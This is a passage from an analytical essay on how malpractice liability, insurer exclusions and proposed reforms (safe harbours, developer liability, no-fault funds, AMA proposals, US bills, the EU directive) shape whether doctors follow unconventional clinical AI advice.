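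The guidance also affects how software presents advice. Software that gives one specific recommendation normally fails the third condition, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that it is unclear how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. A developer could hardly argue this for a treatment most doctors reject. It would be safer to list the treatment among several options, which makes the advice less forceful but still lets the doctor see the treatment.

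A hospital may also be liable for buying software that gives recommendations below the standard of care, so its purchasing committee may test each system by how closely it follows guidelines. That test would exclude dangerous systems along with any that improve on the guidelines. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that decision-support tools should reflect evidence-based medicine. It plans to work with specialist societies, regulators and developers on standards for citing, evaluating and explaining the evidence. Such standards would help doctors judge unfamiliar advice, but strict ones could block any recommendation that no published study yet supports.

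Filtering removes advice before the overseer can reject it, so it is not suppression, but it can harm patients more. In the earlier invented example, doctors received 20,000 unconventional recommendations and accepted half, while liability caused a net loss of 56 healthy life-years. Suppose a filter removes half of those recommendations at random. Doctors lose 5,000 recommendations they would have followed, even though the fall in recorded overrides from 10,000 to 5,000 looks like an improvement. If those 5,000 were worth 0.028 healthy life-years each on average, like the suppressed advice in that example, patients lose another 140 healthy life-years.

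A hospital can filter a system's advice selectively, because it can follow hundreds of patients and learn how often the system's departures from consensus turn out well, which no single doctor can do. If the hospital blocked advice based on these results, rather than for being unusual, the filter would protect patients and give doctors better reason to trust the advice that remained.

### What insurers have begun to exclude

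Insurers can discourage the use of AI by refusing to cover it. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI dated January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, describes them. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and images. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis would fit that definition, but it is less clear whether software that only scores a mammogram would.

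The lawyer Alana McMullin says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. She expects insurers to adopt them quickly, but told Carrier Management (2026) in July that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do. This may not be clear until businesses renew their policies.

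The exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which covers a business for accidents such as a visitor's fall. Doctors have separate malpractice policies, and it is unclear whether those insurers will copy the wording. Some insurers have gone further in other kinds of professional cover. *The AI Coverage Gap*, published by McMullin's law firm, Lathrop GPM, describes "absolute" AI exclusions in policies for company directors, employers and fiduciaries. Some overseers outside medicine, such as pension plan managers, may therefore lose cover before doctors do.

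If a malpractice policy excluded every claim connected with AI, a doctor could be uninsured whether she followed the advice or rejected it. Her simplest protection would be not to consult the system. A narrower exclusion might leave her covered only when she used approved systems, or only when the advice matched guidelines. The insurer would then also be limiting which AI advice she could follow without losing coverage.

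### How the reforms compare in the model

In the earlier model, L is the liability pressure on a doctor if she follows unconventional advice and the treatment fails, and M is the pressure if she wrongly rejects the advice. The confidence she needs before following the advice rises with L and falls with M. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a confidence threshold of 0.50 is best for patients.

Suppose L is now 3b and M is b, where b is the weight she puts on the patient getting the right treatment. These values are invented, and they assume that following the advice is the riskier choice, which the mock-juror experiments leave in doubt. The table shows how several reforms would change the threshold.

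| Reform | L | M | Confidence the doctor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3b | b | 0.67 |
| AI advice becomes the standard of care | 0 | 3b | 0.20 |
| Law protects the doctor only when she follows the advice | 0 | b | 0.33 |
| Developer pays half when its advice was wrong | 1.5b | b | 0.56 |
| Hospital or public fund pays for either mistake | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A reform can reduce suppression and still go too far. Under the reforms in the second and third rows, doctors would accept advice they thought was probably wrong. The last row assumes the doctor faces no other consequences, such as discipline or damage to her reputation.

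### Making AI advice the standard of care

Under this reform, the doctor would be negligent if she rejected the advice but not if she followed it, as in Dai and Singh's "emerging" scheme. The shift could happen gradually. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may evolve to include AI, and *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* points out that this doesn't require legislation. Doctors, hospitals and developers could test systems in prospective trials, adopt those that worked, and persuade their colleagues to do the same.

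Frakes and Jena's results suggest that such a duty might change behaviour more than a permission would, but in the reforms they studied, courts could learn the better practice from other doctors. With AI advice, a court would first have to decide which system set the standard. If one approved system recommended 15 milligrams and another recommended 75, a doctor could breach the standard whatever she did. Software updates might also change the proper dose overnight, without any new evidence that a doctor could examine. A doctor who had information the system lacked, such as a symptom the patient had mentioned only to her, would take a legal risk by acting on it. The gradual route avoids most of these problems, but only because the profession accepts the advice first, at which point the advice is no longer unconventional.

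### A safe harbour for validated systems

A *safe harbour* protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. A legislature could protect any doctor who followed advice from a system that had passed an official test. This would remove L for the approved systems, but courts would still decide what happens to doctors who reject the advice.

If courts never penalise a doctor for giving the usual treatment, M is zero and protecting only the doctors who follow the advice lowers the threshold to the ideal 0.50. If courts sometimes do, as the radiology experiments suggest they might, the same protection pushes the threshold below 0.50, and a doctor who doubts the advice would have a legal reason to follow it anyway. The legislature could prevent this by also protecting a doctor who examined the advice and rejected it for recorded reasons.

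The most encouraging evidence comes from trustees, who seem to have used their freedom under the prudent investor rule selectively. But beneficiaries could still sue under that rule over a badly constructed portfolio. Doctors would be held to a much lower standard under a safe harbour that excused every decision to follow an approved system.

A safe harbour for approved systems could defeat its own purpose if officials scored them against existing guidelines, because the safest way to pass would be to make no unconventional recommendations. Average accuracy is also a poor test, because it can hide a high error rate among the unconventional recommendations. A useful safe harbour would need evidence of patient outcomes from the particular kind of advice it protected.

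### Laakmann's medical judgment rule

Anna Laakmann's proposal, which does not depend on official approval of any system, borrows from the *business judgment rule*. Under that rule, courts do not second-guess company directors who made an informed decision in good faith, even if it turned out badly. As Geistfeld describes the proposal in Jotwell, a doctor who departed from custom would have the same protection if the doctor had considered how well the general evidence and customary treatment suited the particular patient, and if doctor and patient had agreed on the departure after sharing all the material information.

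The rule would remove L for a doctor who could show that she made the decision properly. An oncologist might tell a patient that colleagues would give 15 milligrams but the software recommends 75. She might also explain how often such recommendations have proved right and what an overdose could do. If the patient chose the higher dose and was harmed by it, the patient could challenge how they reached the decision but not the dose itself.

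This suits a patient with cancer who has time to discuss her options. It would rarely help in septic shock, when the patient may be unconscious, or in radiology, where the specialist often never meets the patient. With opaque software, a doctor who does not know why the system chose a dose, or how often it is wrong, also has little material information to share.

Geistfeld raises two doubts. The proposal depends on patients understanding enough for their consent to justify limiting the doctor's duty, and Laakmann is unclear about whether the new duty would also give patients new grounds to sue. A patient might argue that her doctor should have told her about a recommendation the doctor rejected. Such claims would raise M and so discourage overrides, including sensible ones. Laakmann expects that the rule might need new statutes, panels to screen claims and self-regulation by health care organisations.

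Consent may also be a weaker check than it looks, because patients tend to rely on their doctor's advice, and an oncologist who earned more from a higher dose could present it favourably. In Dai and Singh's model, liability sometimes offsets that temptation. The medical judgment rule would remove that check whenever the patient had agreed.

### Moving liability to developers or hospitals

Moving liability to the developer reduces the doctor's liability for only one of two mistakes. If the software wrongly recommends 75 milligrams and the doctor follows it, the developer has contributed to the injury and can share the cost. If the software is right and the doctor rejects it, the developer has done nothing wrong, and the doctor still faces any claim alone. Developer liability therefore lowers L but not M. In the table, giving the developer a half share lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.56,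 and a full share would lower it to 0.33.

A hospital that accepted all liability for its doctors' decisions would pay for either mistake, so the doctor would have no financial reason to prefer one to the other. But the hospital would have the same fear of lawsuits. It could forbid the 75-milligram dose or switch off the feature that recommends it, and either step would affect every doctor on staff.

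The main argument for developer liability is that the developer can find and correct an error that no single doctor would notice. The model by Luan, Singh and Dai supports this. But a company that had to pay for its mistakes might instead make its advice more conventional, or leave the market if it could not buy insurance.

Currie and MacLeod's study of births gives some reason for caution about moving liability from doctors to hospitals. Preventable complications fell after reforms that probably tied doctors' liability more closely to their own mistakes, and moving liability to hospitals would weaken that link.

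### No-fault compensation

A *no-fault* scheme would pay injured patients from a fund whether or not anyone had been negligent. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* suggests that this could suit software that is opaque and keeps changing as it learns, because it may be impossible to establish why such a system made a mistake. Doctors, hospitals and developers could pay for the fund through fees, such as a charge for each patient whose care involved the software.

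Congress created a comparable scheme for vaccine injuries, and Florida and Virginia have funds for certain birth injuries. Florida finances its fund through a fee on doctors and a tax on each birth. These schemes tend to compensate more people than lawsuits do. However, disputes over which cases belong in the Florida scheme have led to duplicate litigation and sometimes left hospitals liable for doctors' errors.

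An AI fund would face similar disputes. It could fairly easily classify a fivefold overdose given on the software's advice as an AI injury. A patient whose doctor rejected correct advice and gave the usual dose has also been harmed, but her injury looks like the ordinary progress of cancer. If the fund paid only the overdosed patient and barred her from suing, L would disappear while M remained. To treat the two mistakes alike, the fund would also have to cover harm from rejected advice.

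The fund would not need proof of negligence, but it would still have to decide whether the treatment or the disease had caused the harm. If everyone paid the same fee, the fund would also give nobody a financial reason to be careful. Higher fees for developers and hospitals with more injuries would restore some of that incentive, but also some of the incentive to filter unusual advice.

A no-fault compensation scheme might leave much unchanged. Sweden already has one, and the Stockholm panels still dismissed most of the flags that only the software had raised. Frakes and Gruber's study of military patients suggests that care need not get worse when patients can't sue, but those patients had no compensation fund like the one proposed here.

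### Telling jurors how often the software is wrong

Courts could admit evidence of an AI system's error rates without changing the standard of care. In the radiology experiments, this evidence made mock jurors more lenient. It would mostly lower M, because it helps a doctor defend her decision to reject the advice.

Evidence of error rates could make doctors more likely to refuse good advice to use an unconventional treatment. This would happen if the evidence made it safer to reject advice but no safer to follow it. For a doctor with L at 3b and M at b, M would shrink, and if it fell to zero, her threshold for following the advice would rise from 0.67 to 0.80.

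Figures showing that the software was usually right would have the opposite effect, because they would help a doctor whose departure from custom had failed. The figures would need to cover the kind of recommendation the doctor followed. A jury told only that the system in the earlier example was 95 per cent accurate might think the doctor had relied on near-certain advice, when the system's recommendations of the higher dose were right only about two times in three. For many unconventional recommendations nobody has the relevant figure, so each side could choose the average that suited its case.

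### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA has long regarded liability as an obstacle to AI. Its *White House AI Action Plan* states that doctors' concerns about liability "create hesitation around adoption" and asks for limits on their liability for AI errors. Its advocacy document on state law, *AI State Advocacy Policy Priorities*, covers liability for the "use or non-use" of AI, which correspond to L and M. These documents show that doctors' representatives worry about liability, but they do not measure how many recommendations doctors reject because of it.

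On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a liability framework that gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarises its argument that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control how others build and deploy it. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnity clauses in developers' contracts.

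In November the association asked for legislation. Its proposals, which Bettelheim describes, have four main parts:

- Federal and state laws would protect doctors when an AI product injured a patient even though they had used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance.
- They would also have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and other organisations that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that resulted.

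The last proposal extends an older policy. In Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice*, the AMA says that whoever mandates the use of AI "must be assigned all applicable liability", and that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses.

The AMA's best example is a system that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to check. The threat of liability cannot make her more careful about an error she cannot detect. The argument is weaker for a fivefold dose, because any oncologist would notice it was unusual and could investigate before giving it.

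In the model, the shield resembles the third row of the table. It protects a doctor who followed harmful advice, but it does not obviously protect one who rejected good advice, because the product did not cause the resulting injury. A measure designed to relieve doctors of liability could therefore push them to accept doubtful recommendations.

The protection would depend heavily on what "as intended" meant. To fall outside FDA regulation, software must be intended for doctors who review its reasoning and do not rely primarily on its recommendations. A doctor who followed an unexplained recommendation against her own judgement might not have used the software as intended, and so might lose the protection. If courts read the phrase that way, doctors would be least protected when they followed unconventional advice.

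### The case against a shield

The usual objection is that doctors who cannot be sued will check AI advice less carefully. Liu and Wu's experiment with shared responsibility gives this some support, although the drop in accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance. The birth studies also support it, but the study of military patients does not. Patients depend more on the doctor's check when the advice is unusual, because existing guidelines then offer no protection against a mistake.

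Patients could also go uncompensated. Suppose a doctor follows a mistaken recommendation and the shield protects her. The patient must then sue the developer, prove that the software was defective and overcome any licence clause that leaves final decisions to doctors, like the one that protected the developer in the Alabama case. Even if the patient wins, a small company may be unable to pay, and its insurer may have excluded AI. The AMA's demand for compulsory insurance addresses this, but it would need insurers to sell cover that some are trying to withdraw.

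A legislature could reduce the risk by protecting the doctor only if the patient has another solvent defendant to sue. It could also keep doctors liable for ignoring obvious warning signs. Some parties would still disagree about who should pay for monitoring. Hospitals generally want developers to do it, according to Bettelheim, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

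### Bills, laws and experiments in December 2026

Three bills in the US Congress point in different directions:

- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from most civil claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor uses their software, provided that they publish specified information about it. The doctor would remain responsible, so this is nearly the reverse of the AMA's proposal. It could raise L by leaving her as the main defendant.
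- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings.
- The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify to prescribe drugs if the state and the FDA had authorised it. There would then be no overseer to suppress the advice.

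All three will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A doctor can still use other defences, such as arguing that her decision was reasonable. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, published a model state law on AI medical services, also in January 2026. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) cites the model law alongside a December 2025 presidential order against state laws that obstruct a national AI policy. States that write their own liability rules may therefore face federal opposition.

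Utah and a company called Doctronic are testing AI that renews prescriptions. Under the plan announced in January 2026, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software acted alone. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance, and Utah was considering shared liability in October 2026, as Tanner reports. Anderson thinks the insurance may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some liability. The test will show whether an insurer can price the risk of autonomous AI, but renewing a drug that a doctor has already prescribed is about as conventional as medical advice can be, and a company that pays for its own mistakes has little reason to start with less conventional advice.

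The European Union has gone furthest in making developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

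The directive does not change the standard of care for doctors, which national law still sets. It gives a patient harmed by a dose the software recommended another party to sue, but does little for a patient whose doctor rejected correct advice. A wrong recommendation does not by itself prove that the software is defective, since a safe and useful system will sometimes be wrong. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A European oncologist considering the 75-milligram dose will therefore still have to ask whether her country's courts would accept it.
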